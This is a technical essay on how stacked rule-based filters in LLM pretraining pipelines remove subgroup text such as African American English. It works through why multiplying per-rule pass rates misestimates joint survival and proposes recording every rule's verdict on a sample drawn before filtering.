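# Measuring how much subgroup text survives stacked filter rules: joint survival against multiplied pass rates

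## What stacked filter rules do to text

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, which they filter before training. Many of the filters are short hand-written rules, such as a minimum number of words, a list of forbidden words, or a cap on the share of lines that end in an ellipsis. A document usually has to pass all of them, so the share of web text that reaches a model depends on the rules' combined effect. This share can differ between kinds of writing. Rules written with edited prose in mind may remove informal posts at a higher rate than news articles, or remove more text in African American English (AAE), the variety of English that many African Americans use.

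A subgroup is any set of texts whose removal somebody wants to measure, and it may be defined by dialect, register, author or source. One way to measure how much of a subgroup's text survives is to run all the rules and count what is left. The other is to multiply together the shares of documents that pass each rule separately. Multiplication needs less data, but it assumes that the rules act independently, and rules that test related features of a text often do not.

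### From a web crawl to training text

Most pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that releases regular snapshots of the web. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, Raffel and colleagues reported that the archive then yielded about 20 terabytes of text a month. They described most of it as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Developers therefore clean the text in several steps, whose order varies. One program extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Others discard pages from blocked sites, identify the language, apply the hand-written rules and delete duplicates. Some pipelines finish with a trained classifier that scores the remaining pages for quality.

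A rule is a yes-or-no test on a document, and it fires when the document fails the test. A pass-all stack is a set of rules under which the pipeline keeps a document only if no rule fires. A page that fails only one of twelve rules is therefore removed, just like a page that fails all twelve.

### The C4 and Gopher rules

Raffel and colleagues built their training corpus, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), with one of the first widely copied rule sets. They kept only lines of at least three words that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or any word from a public blocklist of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. They also discarded pages that langdetect, an open-source language identifier, did not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.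 Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that filtering removed about two thirds of the pages, leaving 365 million of the 1.1 billion identified as English. They also found that the blocklist removed AAE at a far higher rate than White-aligned English.

Two of the C4 rules edit a page before another rule tests it. Suppose a page has ten sentences, one to a line, and seven of the lines lack end punctuation. The punctuation rule deletes those seven, leaving three sentences, so the five-sentence minimum removes the page. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, turned the punctuation rule into a test on the whole document, which flags documents where more than half the lines lack end punctuation. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, used Dolma's filter without that test, because the test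 removed many valid texts from pages with a lot of boilerplate.

The other rule set comes from DeepMind, whose researchers wrote it for their language model Gopher and described the model in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It uses simple statistics of the document. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, reimplemented the rules to study whose websites they remove, and listed the thresholds in an appendix:

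| Gopher rule | A page passes if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has between 50 and 100,000 words |
| Word length | its words average between 3 and 10 characters |
| Symbols | it has fewer than 0.1 hash signs or ellipses per word |
| Bullets | fewer than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point |
| Ellipses | fewer than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis |
| Alphabetic words | more than 80% of its words contain at least one letter |
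| Stop words | it contains at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Repetition | repeated material stays under a series of limits |

The repetition entry includes a dozen tests. For instance, duplicate lines may make up no more than 30% of a page's lines and 20% of its characters, and the most common two-word phrase may account for no more than 20% of the characters. The limits tighten for longer phrases, down to 10% for duplicated runs of ten words. Implementations of the rules also differ in small ways, so a survival figure applies only to the implementation used to measure it. Dolma's version, for example, tested the median word length, and Lucy and colleagues changed it back to the mean to match DeepMind's description.

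*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for many languages, gives a reasonable purpose for the stop-word rule. Common function words don't indicate good writing, but a page without any probably either isn't running text or has had its language misidentified. The FineWeb2 pipeline keeps the minimum of two stop words. But the inference assumes standard spelling. A writer who types "2" for "to" and "n" for "and" uses function words often, but the rule doesn't count them.

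### One post through five rules

An invented post shows how this happens:

> missed my bus again lol  
> had 2 walk 2 work @ 6 n it was pourin  
> boss said nothin 4 once  
> gonna b there b4 8 2morrow  
> no more snooze btn 4 me

A human reader can easily understand the text. The table shows the results of applying five rules to it: Dolma's version of the punctuation rule, C4's sentence minimum, and three of the Gopher rules. Anything between spaces counts as a word. The last two columns show the results after an editor adds a full stop to every line, and after the editor also corrects the spelling ("had to walk to work at 6 and it was pouring").

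| Rule | As written | With full stops | With full stops and standard spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of lines end in punctuation | 0 of 5: fires | 5 of 5: passes | 5 of 5: passes |
| At least 5 sentences | 1: fires | 5: passes | 5: passes |
| At least 2 listed stop words | 0: fires | 0: fires | 3: passes |
| More than 80% of words contain a letter | 79%: fires | 79%: fires | 94%: passes |
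| At least 50 words | 33: fires | 33: fires | 33: fires |

The original post triggers all five rules because of just three features. Its missing punctuation triggers two, because a program that splits sentences at full stops has nowhere to split the text. Respelling triggers another two, because each "2" that stands for "to" removes a stop word and adds a word without letters, and the post's short length triggers the fifth. The abbreviations also nearly trigger a sixth rule by lowering the average word length from 3.76 characters in standard spelling to 3.15, just above Gopher's minimum of 3.

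Rules that share a cause tend to reject the same documents, which limits how much text relaxing a single rule can recover. Without the stop-word rule, the post would still fail four others. Even the fully edited version fails the length rule. A 500-word blog entry in the same style would pass the length rule but still fail the spelling rule.

### Pass rates, joint survival and the two products

A rule's pass rate is the share of documents on which it does not fire when applied alone. Joint survival is the share of documents on which no rule in the stack fires, counted directly.

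Suppose a subgroup has 1,000 posts and the stack has two rules. The punctuation rule rejects 300 of the posts and the stop-word rule rejects 200, so the subgroup's pass rates are 70% and 80%. Both rules reject 150 of the same posts. The stack therefore removes 300 + 200 − 150 = 350 posts, leaving 650, and joint survival is 65%.

An analyst who knows the group's two pass rates but not how much the rules overlap might multiply the rates to get 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. This own-rate product forecasts the group's survival from pass rates measured within the group. An analyst with no figures for the group might use corpus-wide pass rates instead. If the rules fire on 1,000 and 500 of the 10,000 posts, those rates are 90% and 95%, and the pooled-rate product is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. In this example, the group's true survival rate is 65%, so the own-rate product overstates removal and the pooled-rate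 product understates it. The direction of the errors depends on the overlap between the rules and on how far the group's pass rates differ from everyone else's.

### What current pipelines remove

Developers still stack rules of this kind, and the losses are large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and had 38.7 billion left after the rule-based stage. Length filters alone removed 103.4 billion documents, filters for pages with too few letters and digits removed 56.5 billion, and repetition filters removed 32.1 billion. The English filter, with a threshold of 0.65 instead of C4's 0.99, removed 6.2 billion. A late step that combined C4's five-sentence minimum with a test for questionable sentences removed 9.3 billion.

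The removals reported for each step sum to 216.9 billion documents, but the total fell by only 213.9 billion, from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion. The starting figure is probably slightly too low, since a figure of about 255.6 billion would close the gap and also fit the published survival rate of 15.1% and the percentages given for each step. With either starting figure, the steps removed about 85% of the documents.

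The removal counts for each step need more careful reading than the total. Ettinger and colleagues call their heuristic filters commutative, meaning that the same documents survive in any order. This is strictly true only of filters that don't change the text, and one of their steps deletes lines. Even where it is true, a different order would change the count for each step, because a page that is both short and repetitive is counted under whichever filter runs first. The 32.1 billion documents removed for repetition had already passed the length and symbol filters, so that count can't be used to calculate the repetition rules' pass rate on the original pool.

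A 13-stage pipeline from the company BluBridge keeps the Gopher thresholds almost unchanged. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report in *FLUX* that it reduced 424.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 37.6 billion, or 8.84%. Most of that loss is text in other languages, which the pipeline sets aside for separate use. Of the roughly 81 billion tokens that passed the language test, a little under half survived the remaining stages. The removals listed by stage don't account for about 9.4 billion of the missing tokens. The pipeline also tests for stop words twice. Gopher's minimum of two stop words removed about 400,000 documents, and a later rule requiring stop words to make up at least 20% of the text removed another 6.6 million.

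The same paper gives a reason why developers accept such losses. The team had 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication when it used only URL and language filters. Adding document-level rules, including Gopher's and the C4 blocklist, cut this to 23.4 billion. But small models trained on equal amounts of each text averaged 44.24 across nine benchmarks with the rules and 41.76 without them. Those benchmarks test school knowledge and commonsense reasoning, so a model could score higher on them and still handle informal or dialectal English worse.

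Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* that retention in an earlier BluBridge pipeline with 24 filters depended heavily on the program that extracted the text from HTML. With one extractor, 49.96% of tokens survived the filters, and with another, 19.44%. They label their list of removals by filter "sequential", but the percentages add up to about 108.6%, which is impossible if each filter ran only on the text that the previous ones had left.

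These tables all give removals by step or by filter for a whole corpus. They don't separate AAE from other English, or forum posts from press releases, so a reader cannot work out what share of each kind of text the length filters removed. Lucy and colleagues did break removals down by website owners' topics, occupations and regions, but not by their dialects. They ran each filter separately, counting the Gopher rules as one filter, and acknowledged that real pipelines layer filters.

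## When multiplying pass rates gives the wrong answer

An analyst who forecasts a group's survival by multiplying corpus-wide pass rates assumes that the rules fire independently and that the group passes each rule as often as the rest of the corpus does. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The arithmetic is simplest for a single group when the analyst knows that group's own pass rates.

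### Two rules and their overlap

Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of the group's documents on which two rules fire, and let b be the share on which both fire. Adding f₁ and f₂ counts the documents in b twice, so the stack removes f₁ + f₂ − b, and

joint survival = 1 − f₁ − f₂ + b.

The pass rates are 1 − f₁ and 1 − f₂. Multiplying them gives

own-rate product = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − f₁ − f₂ + f₁f₂.

The two expressions differ only in their last term, so

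joint survival − own-rate product = b − f₁f₂.

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two firings, which is their actual overlap minus the overlap they would have if the rules were independent. If it is positive, the rules tend to reject the same documents, and multiplying their own pass rates overstates removal. If it is negative, they tend to reject different documents, and multiplying understates removal.

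Suppose each of two rules fires on 30% of the group. If the rules were independent, they would overlap on 9% of the group and together remove 51%. If the overlap is only 2%, they remove 30 + 30 − 2 = 58%. If it is 25%, they remove 35%. Each rule's pass rate is 70% in all three cases, so the pass rates alone don't determine how much the stack removes.

The identity assumes that both rules test the same version of each document. C4 deletes lines under its punctuation rule before it applies the five-sentence minimum, so an analyst first has to decide which version of the page to test against that minimum.

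### How far off the product can be

The overlap of two rules can't be larger than the smaller firing rate. It also can't be smaller than zero, or than f₁ + f₂ − 1 when the rates add up to more than 100%. With two rules that each fire on 30%, joint survival must therefore lie between 40% and 70%. For any number of rules,

1 − (sum of the firing rates) ≤ joint survival ≤ lowest pass rate,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Survival reaches the upper bound when the strictest rule alone already rejects every document that any other rule rejects. When the firing rates sum to 100% or less, it reaches the lower bound if no document trips more than one rule.

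For two rules, the product is never off by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. With more rules, it can overstate removal by more than it can understate it. If twelve rules each fire on 5% of a group's text, the product of the group's own pass rates is 0.95¹² = 54%, but joint survival can be anywhere from 40% to 95%. The product can therefore understate removal by at most 14 points but overstate it by as many as 41. If the twelve rules each fire on only 1%, the product is 88.6% and the bounds are 88% and 99%, so it can understate removal by less than one point. Even in the worst case, with very many rules whose firing rates sum to 100%, the understatement stays below 37 points (1/e). The product of own rates can therefore understate removal by a lot only when the rules together reject much of the group's text and rarely reject the same text.

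### Three rules and the limits of pairwise correlation

With three rules, let b₁₂, b₁₃ and b₂₃ be the overlaps of the pairs and t the share on which all three fire. Then

joint survival = 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) + (b₁₂ + b₁₃ + b₂₃) − t.

A document that fails all three rules appears three times in the first bracket and three times in the second, so these counts cancel. Without the last term, the formula would count it as a survivor.

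The own-rate product expands in the same way, with f₁f₂ in place of b₁₂ and f₁f₂f₃ in place of t. If c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are the covariances of the pairs, the difference is

joint survival − own-rate product = (c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃) − (t − f₁f₂f₃).

Positive correlation between every pair of rules does not guarantee that the product overstates removal, because the triple overlap has a minus sign. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, all three rules fire on 100, each rule fires alone on a different 200, and no rule fires on the remaining 300. Each rule then has a firing rate of 30%, and every pair overlaps on 100 posts, more than the 90 that independence predicts. But joint survival is 30%, while the own-rate product is 0.7³ = 34.3%, so the product understates removal. The covariances add up to 0.03, and the triple overlap exceeds its expected value under independence by 0.10 − 0.027 = 0.073, so joint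 survival minus the product is 0.03 − 0.073 = −0.043.

The pairwise overlaps look large because the same 100 posts account for all of them. A stack of twelve rules has 66 pairs but 4,083 possible overlaps of two or more rules, so a correlation matrix leaves out most of what determines survival.

### When the direction of the error is certain

Association among rule firings, a stronger condition than pairwise correlation, guarantees that joint survival is at least the own-rate product. Call a summary of a document's firings increasing if an extra firing can never lower it. Examples are the number of rules that fire and whether at least one of the first two fires. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) defined variables as associated if every two increasing summaries of them have a covariance of zero or more. They showed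 that if yes-or-no variables are associated, the chance that all of them are zero is at least the product of their separate chances of being zero. When the variables are firings, all of them are zero exactly when the document survives every rule.

For three rules, joint survival is at least the product of the three pass rates. The share that passes the first two rules is at least the product of their pass rates. Passing both of those rules has non-negative covariance with passing the third, so joint survival is at least that share multiplied by the third pass rate.

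In the example of 1,000 posts, this argument fails at its first step. At least one of the first two rules fires on 500 posts, and the third rule fires on 100 of those, or 20%, compared with 30% of all posts. The third rule is therefore negatively correlated with at least one of the first two firing, even though it is positively correlated with each of them.

Esary and colleagues wanted the result for engineering. A device whose parts are connected in series works only while every part works, just as a document survives a pass-all stack only if it passes every rule. When the parts' states are associated, multiplying their reliabilities never overestimates the device's reliability. The later journal article *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) also states that any subset of an associated set is associated. So if association holds for a full filter stack, it still holds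 after a developer switches off a rule.

Testing every pair of summaries is impractical for a long stack, but an argument about causes can replace the test. Suppose texts differ in a hidden trait, such as informality, that no rule fires less often as informality rises, and that the rules fire independently among texts of equal informality. Then the firings are associated. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, proved a more general version for exam questions, where the hidden trait is ability and the chance of a correct answer rises with it.

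Two facts from Esary and colleagues give a short proof that rule firings are associated. Independent quantities are associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of associated quantities. In the proof, each text has an informality score and one random number per rule, all drawn independently. A rule fires when its random number exceeds a threshold that never rises with informality. Raising the score or any random number therefore never stops a rule from firing, so the firings are associated. The proof also covers several independent traits, such as informality and badly extracted HTML, as long as no trait makes any rule less likely to fire.

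Software engineers met the hidden-trait problem when they ran independently written programs side by side, hoping that one would be right where another was wrong. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model of programs failing on the same input, in which some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. In this model, the chance that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

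*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Squaring that rate gives 0.0034%, but two independently chosen programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. The review also describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 independently developed programs on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

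For filter rules, the firing rate at each level of informality is the equivalent of difficulty. The overlap between two rules exceeds f₁f₂ by the covariance of their rates across texts, which is simply the variance if both rules have the same rate at every level. A direct link between rules can add more overlap, as when one missing full stop affects both a punctuation rule and a sentence count.

### Rules that reject different texts

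The hidden-trait argument doesn't hold when a trait raises one rule's firing rate and lowers another's. Length is a likely example. A 20-word page fails Gopher's 50-word minimum but has few chances to contain a word on C4's blocklist. A 5,000-word page passes the minimum but has many more chances to contain a blocked word. Among texts that differ mainly in length, these two rules would tend to reject different pages. Gopher's lower and upper word limits, treated as separate rules, can never fire on the same page.

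Littlewood and colleagues discuss the same possibility for software. If two teams must use different languages and methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and the covariance can become negative. Engineers want negative covariance because a redundant system needs only one correct program. In a pass-all stack, however, it lowers joint survival, because rules that reject different documents remove the most text.

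At the extreme, no document trips more than one rule, and joint survival equals 1 minus the sum of the firing rates. This is the lower Fréchet bound, so the own-rate product can't overstate removal. Joag-Dev and Proschan studied a general condition of this kind, negative association, the counterpart of association, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*. The multinomial distribution, which describes counts when each item falls into exactly one category, satisfies it.

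A real stack probably contains some pairs of rules that remove the same text more often than independence would predict, and others that do so less often. For example, a punctuation rule and a stop-word rule may remove many of the same informal posts, while a length rule and a blocklist rarely remove the same ones. The net error from multiplying pass rates then depends on how removals overlap across all the rules, and only a direct count of survivors can determine it.

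### The group's own rates and the corpus's rates

The pass rates so far were measured on the group itself. Measuring them on a mixed corpus adds another error, which occurs even when the rules are independent within every group.

Suppose informal texts make up 20% of a corpus. Two rules each fire on 50% of the informal texts and 5% of the rest, and they fire independently within each kind of text. Each rule fires on 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% of the whole corpus, so its pooled pass rate is 86%. Multiplying the two pooled pass rates gives 0.86² = 74%. But 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of informal texts and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of other texts pass both rules, so 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 90.25% = 77.2% of the whole corpus survives.

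The forecast of 74% is therefore 49 points too high for informal text, 16 points too low for other text and 3 points too low for the corpus. Two analysts could calculate correctly from the same data and still disagree about whether assuming independence understates removal, because they tested different claims. An analyst who checks the whole corpus would find more surviving text than the product predicts, while one who checks informal text would find only a third as much as it predicts.

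The firings are correlated in the corpus because group is a hidden trait that affects both rules. A document that trips one rule is more likely to be informal, so it is also more likely to trip the other. The same can happen inside a subgroup. If an AAE sample mixes short social media posts with long essays, multiplying its overall pass rates uses AAE's own rates, but for the posts those rates are pooled with the essays' rates.

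*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about the claim, common among researchers, that language models agree with each other too much. It shows that any such finding depends on the chosen model of independence and on which language models and questions are included. Under the simplest model of independence, two language models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree on each question with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). But if some are better at mathematics and others at writing, a single accuracy for each may be the wrong starting point. A corpus-wide pass rate has the same weakness when some kinds of text fail a rule far more often than others.

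### Separating overlap from differences in pass rates

The two errors can be measured separately. Let S be a group's joint survival, pᵢ its own pass rate on rule i, and qᵢ the pooled pass rate on that rule. Write ∏ for a product over all the rules and Σ for a sum over them. Multiplying and dividing by the own-rate product gives

S / ∏qᵢ = (S / ∏pᵢ) × ∏(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

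log(S / ∏qᵢ) = log(S / ∏pᵢ) + Σ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The left side compares the group's joint survival with the product of the corpus's pooled pass rates, and is negative when that product understates removal. The overlap term on the right, log(S / ∏pᵢ), compares joint survival with the product of the group's own pass rates. The rate term, Σ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), measures how the group's pass rates differ from the corpus's. The table uses natural logarithms. Its first row covers the earlier set of 1,000 posts, on which the punctuation and stop-word rules overlapped heavily.

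| Case | Joint survival | Own-rate product | Pooled-rate product | Overlap term | Rate term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts tripping punctuation and stop-word rules | 65% | 56% | 85.5% | +0.15 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Informal text, independent rules | 25% | 25% | 74% | 0 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Other text, same rules | 90.3% | 90.3% | 74% | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Whole corpus, same rules | 77.2% | 74% | 74% | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
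| Average pass rates of 70%, 2% overlap | 42% | 49% | 49% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Twelve rules with heavy overlap | 70% | 28.2% | 54% | +0.91 | −0.65 | +0.26 |

The own-rate product understates a group's removal exactly when the overlap term is negative. The pooled-rate product understates it exactly when the sum of the two terms is negative. A group that trips the rules more often than average therefore usually loses more text than the pooled-rate product predicts, but not always. In the last row, twelve rules each fire on 5% of the corpus and 10% of the group, but they overlap so heavily within the group that 70% of its text survives. The pooled-rate product predicts 54% survival, which overstates the group's removal.

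A group's pass rates are sometimes enough to show whether the pooled-rate product overstates or understates its removal. The group's joint survival can't exceed its lowest pass rate, so if any of its pass rates is below the product, the product must understate removal, however much the rules overlap. In the example, informal text passes each rule at 50%, well below the product of 74%. A group's removal also can't exceed the sum of its firing rates, so if that sum is less than the removal the product predicts, the product must overstate removal. Other text in the example has firing rates that sum to 10%, while the product predicts 26% removal.

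The rate term also splits by rule. In the first row of the table, the punctuation rule contributes log(0.70/0.90) = −0.25 and the stop-word rule log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. These figures show where the group's pass rates differ most from the corpus's, but not how much text would return if a developer dropped one rule, because some of the text that rule removes would still fail the other.

Logarithms are undefined if a rule rejects all of the group's text. Differences in percentage points avoid this problem, but they don't split neatly by rule. For the same posts, the pooled-rate product is 20.5 points higher than actual survival. Overlap raises survival 9 points above the own-rate product, and the difference in pass rates puts the own-rate product 29.5 points below the pooled-rate product.

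### Earlier measures of shared failure

Research on algorithmic decisions uses similar comparisons. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether the same people fail with every system they meet, like a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. They called this outcome homogenization and measured it with two kinds of ratio:

individual ratio = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

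group ratio = average over groups of the product of each group's own failure rates / product of the pooled failure rates

They considered three weightings for the group average: by frequency, equally, or with all the weight on the worst-off group. In all three, the numerator of the group ratio multiplies the systems' separate failure rates for a group and doesn't count how often the systems fail the same member. The individual ratio is therefore related to the overlap term, and the group ratio to the rate term.

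Two toy scenarios in their appendix show why the group ratio and the individual ratio aren't interchangeable. Both involve two systems and two groups of people, Alice and Angelique in one and Bob and Bernardo in the other. In the first scenario, one system fails Alice and Bob and the other fails Angelique and Bernardo. In the second, both systems fail Alice and Bob, and neither fails Angelique or Bernardo. Each system fails half of each group in both scenarios, so the group ratio is 1 both times, but the individual ratio is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. If the systems were filter rules and the people were documents, the first scenario would leave no documents and the second would leave half. Multiplying each group's own pass rates would give 25% in both.

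The difference also appeared when Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers on US census records to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The ratios for nine racial groups stayed close to 1, while the ratios for individuals were consistently higher. Differences between the groups' failure rates accounted for little of the overlap.

These ratios count people whom every system fails, whereas a pass-all stack removes a document if any one rule fires. With two rules, this difference changes only the size of the effect, because the same covariance raises both the share of documents on which both rules fire and the share on which neither does. In Littlewood and colleagues' example, the covariance multiplies the chance of a double failure by 110 but raises the chance of a double success only from 98.8% to 99.2%. With three rules, the direction of the effect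 can also change. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, all three rules fire on 10% of posts, compared with an expected 2.7%, for an individual ratio of 3.7, yet fewer posts survive than the product of the pass rates predicts.

The share of cases that every system gets right is the closer match to joint survival. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) also compared this share with an independence baseline in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. For sets of three commercial speech, text or image systems, they calculated how many of the three would fail on each case if each failed independently at its own overall rate. Across eleven datasets, cases where all three systems were right and cases where all three were wrong were both more common than this baseline predicts.

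On a dataset of spoken digits, for instance, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. If the same systems were stacked as filters, so that a recording survived only when all three got it right, multiplying their pass rates would give a joint survival of 30.6%. The reported figures put the true joint survival between 31.0% and 52.8%. The lower limit comes from the shared failures, since a recording that all three get wrong counts as three errors but removes only one recording.

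To explain the pattern, Toups and colleagues tried a model in which a fraction of cases is hard for every system and the systems fail independently within the hard and easy classes. The informal-text example has the same structure, with 20% of documents having a firing rate about 3.6 times the average. Their best fits mostly made 20% to 30% of cases hard, with failure rates two to five times the average, values they regarded as quite extreme. They kept plain independence as their main baseline because what counts as hard depends on who or what is judging.

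They then repeated the comparison for different skin tones, using two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. If each baseline uses that skin tone's own failure rates, as the description suggests, the covariance between the models' failures was positive for one group and negative for the other. An overlap measured on a whole corpus may likewise have the wrong sign for a subgroup within it.

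## Recording every rule's verdict before anything is removed

To measure how rules overlap within a subgroup, an analyst needs every rule's result on the same documents, including those the pipeline would discard. These results form a verdict matrix, a table with one row per document and one column per rule. A cell holds 1 if the rule fires on the document and 0 if it doesn't. A column's average is that rule's firing rate, and joint survival is the share of rows with no 1s.

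The sample has to come from the text before the first rule is applied, because a released corpus contains only text that passed every rule. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report in *Dolma* that they dropped Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters. The post about the missed bus has fewer than 150, so a sample of Dolma's Reddit comments would contain no posts that short and couldn't show how many the length rule removed.

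### Why ordinary pipeline logs fail

Pipelines usually stop testing a document once it fails a rule. Together AI's announcement of a large web dataset, *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), includes sample code for the Gopher rules. The code checks the word count first and returns "False" at the first failure, without recording which rule the document failed. It would reject the 33-word bus post for its length without testing its spelling.

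A log that does name the rule still gives counts that depend on the order of the rules, as Olmo 3's do. The table shows the effect for the earlier set of 1,000 posts, where the punctuation and stop-word rules both fire on 150:

| Rule | Posts on which it fires | Removals logged, punctuation first | Removals logged, stop words first | Posts on which only it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
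| Stop words | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |

The first rule's logged count is its true number of firings, and the last rule's count is the number of posts on which it alone fires. In a longer stack, the count for a rule in between generally matches neither its true number of firings nor the number of posts on which it alone fires.

An analyst also can't use such a log to test independence. With punctuation first, 70% of posts pass the first rule and 650 of the remaining 700 pass the second. Multiplying these rates gives exactly the joint survival rate, 65%. This happens with every early-stopping log, because each rate is calculated only on documents that passed the earlier rules. An analyst who mistook these rates for ordinary pass rates would conclude that the rules were independent, however much they overlapped.

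Developers stop checking a document once it fails a rule to save computing time. NVIDIA's *Quality Assessment & Filtering*, in its NeMo Curator documentation, recommends starting with filters that need little computation. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, repetition filters took 31% of the processing time even though earlier steps had removed nearly two thirds of the documents. But running every rule on a sample costs little. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on this stage for some 250 billion documents, or one dollar for every 22 million. Even at ten times that cost per document, a sample of a million would cost less than a dollar, not counting text extraction.

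### Scores as well as verdicts

Most rules calculate a number and compare it with a threshold. If the matrix stores that number along with the verdict, an analyst can try a 30-word minimum instead of 50 without processing the text again.

Thresholds vary even between copies of the same rule. Together AI's sample code caps documents at 10,000 words. In a copy of the dataset's information page, *RedPajama Data V2*, the code sets the cap at 100,000, although the comment above it still gives 10,000. The announcement's version of the C4 rules requires three sentences, not five. With stored word and sentence counts, an analyst can apply any of these limits. *Suri* (2024), a project on long-form text generation, used the dataset's stored scores to set its own limits, requiring a language score above 0.65 and excluding every page that contained a curly bracket.

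An analyst can apply a new threshold to a stored score, but changing what the score measures requires the original text. For instance, RedPajama-V2 stores the share of a document's words that appear on a general list of stop words. Gopher's stop-word rule uses its own list, so the analyst can't work out its verdict from that share. The matrix therefore needs a stable identifier for each document so that the analyst can find the text and run a new rule on it.

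### Documents or tokens

Suppose group A has 80 posts of 50 tokens each and 20 essays of 1,000 tokens each, and the stack removes 60 posts and 2 essays. Group B has 100 articles of 500 tokens each, and the stack removes 30.

| Group | Documents kept | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 100 (38%) | 19,000 of 24,000 (79%) |
| B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 35,000 of 50,000 (70%) |

Group A loses about twice as large a share of its documents as group B, but a smaller share of its tokens. The matrix should record each document's length so that an analyst can report both how much text remains for training and how many separate pieces of writing survive. The formulas for joint survival and the own-rate product also work for tokens if each document is weighted by its length. This weighting can change the size of the overlap term, and even its sign.

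Document shares and token shares also differ in real data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divided its pages by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted the text. The least predictable part, called the tail, held 72% of the English documents but only 59% of the English tokens, because its pages were shorter. Published removal figures also use different units. Soldaini and colleagues report that Gopher's rules marked 15.23% of characters for removal, which isn't comparable with Olmo 3's document counts.

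The rows of the matrix should also match the documents that the real pipeline tests, because the way text is divided can change which rules it passes. A 33-word comment fails a 50-word minimum by itself but may pass as part of a thread. Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of dividing Reddit text into documents: keeping every post and comment separate, joining the comments in a thread, and joining the comments and the opening post. Small models trained on the separate posts and comments did best on their benchmarks.

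### The sampling frame and the language filter

The sampling frame, the collection from which the analyst draws the sample, often lacks text that a language filter has already removed. Dolma's web text first went through CCNet, an open pipeline that identifies languages and removes repeated paragraphs. Its English filter, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 61.7% of the data by bytes. Together, the CCNet steps reduced the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7 before any Gopher rules ran.

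Most of the text the English filter removed was presumably in other languages. But if the language identifier gives AAE or heavily abbreviated English a low score, the filter also removes some of the subgroup, and a sample drawn afterwards will overstate the subgroup's survival. The share of documents a language filter removes doesn't measure this loss. Olmo 3's English filter removed only 2.44% of the original documents, partly because earlier filters had already removed many non-English pages. It is safer to sample before language identification and record the language score as another column.

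A simple random sample from that point would consist mostly of irrelevant pages. The analyst can instead divide the frame into strata, such as forums and other sites, and sample more heavily where the subgroup is common. Each row then needs a sampling weight equal to 1 divided by the document's chance of selection.

Suppose an analyst samples one in 10 forum pages and one in 100 pages from other sites. The sample contains 1,000 AAE pages from forums, of which 400 survive, and 20 from other sites, of which 16 survive. Without weights, the estimated survival rate for AAE is 416/1,020 = 41%. Weighting each forum page by 10 and each other page by 100 gives 10,000 forum pages and 2,000 others, of which 4,000 and 1,600 survive, and the estimate becomes 5,600/12,000 = 47%. The analyst must define the strata using information available before filtering, such as the web domain, and give every stratum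 some chance of selection.

### When order matters

Whole-document tests are commutative, so each needs only one score and one verdict per document.

The order of the rules matters once one of them deletes lines, as C4's punctuation rule does. Suppose a page has 53 words, including the line "you have 2 items in cart". The page passes a 50-word minimum if the length test runs first, but fails if a boilerplate rule has already deleted that line and left 47 words. Deleting lines can also help a page pass, for example by removing a price list that would have triggered a limit on digits.

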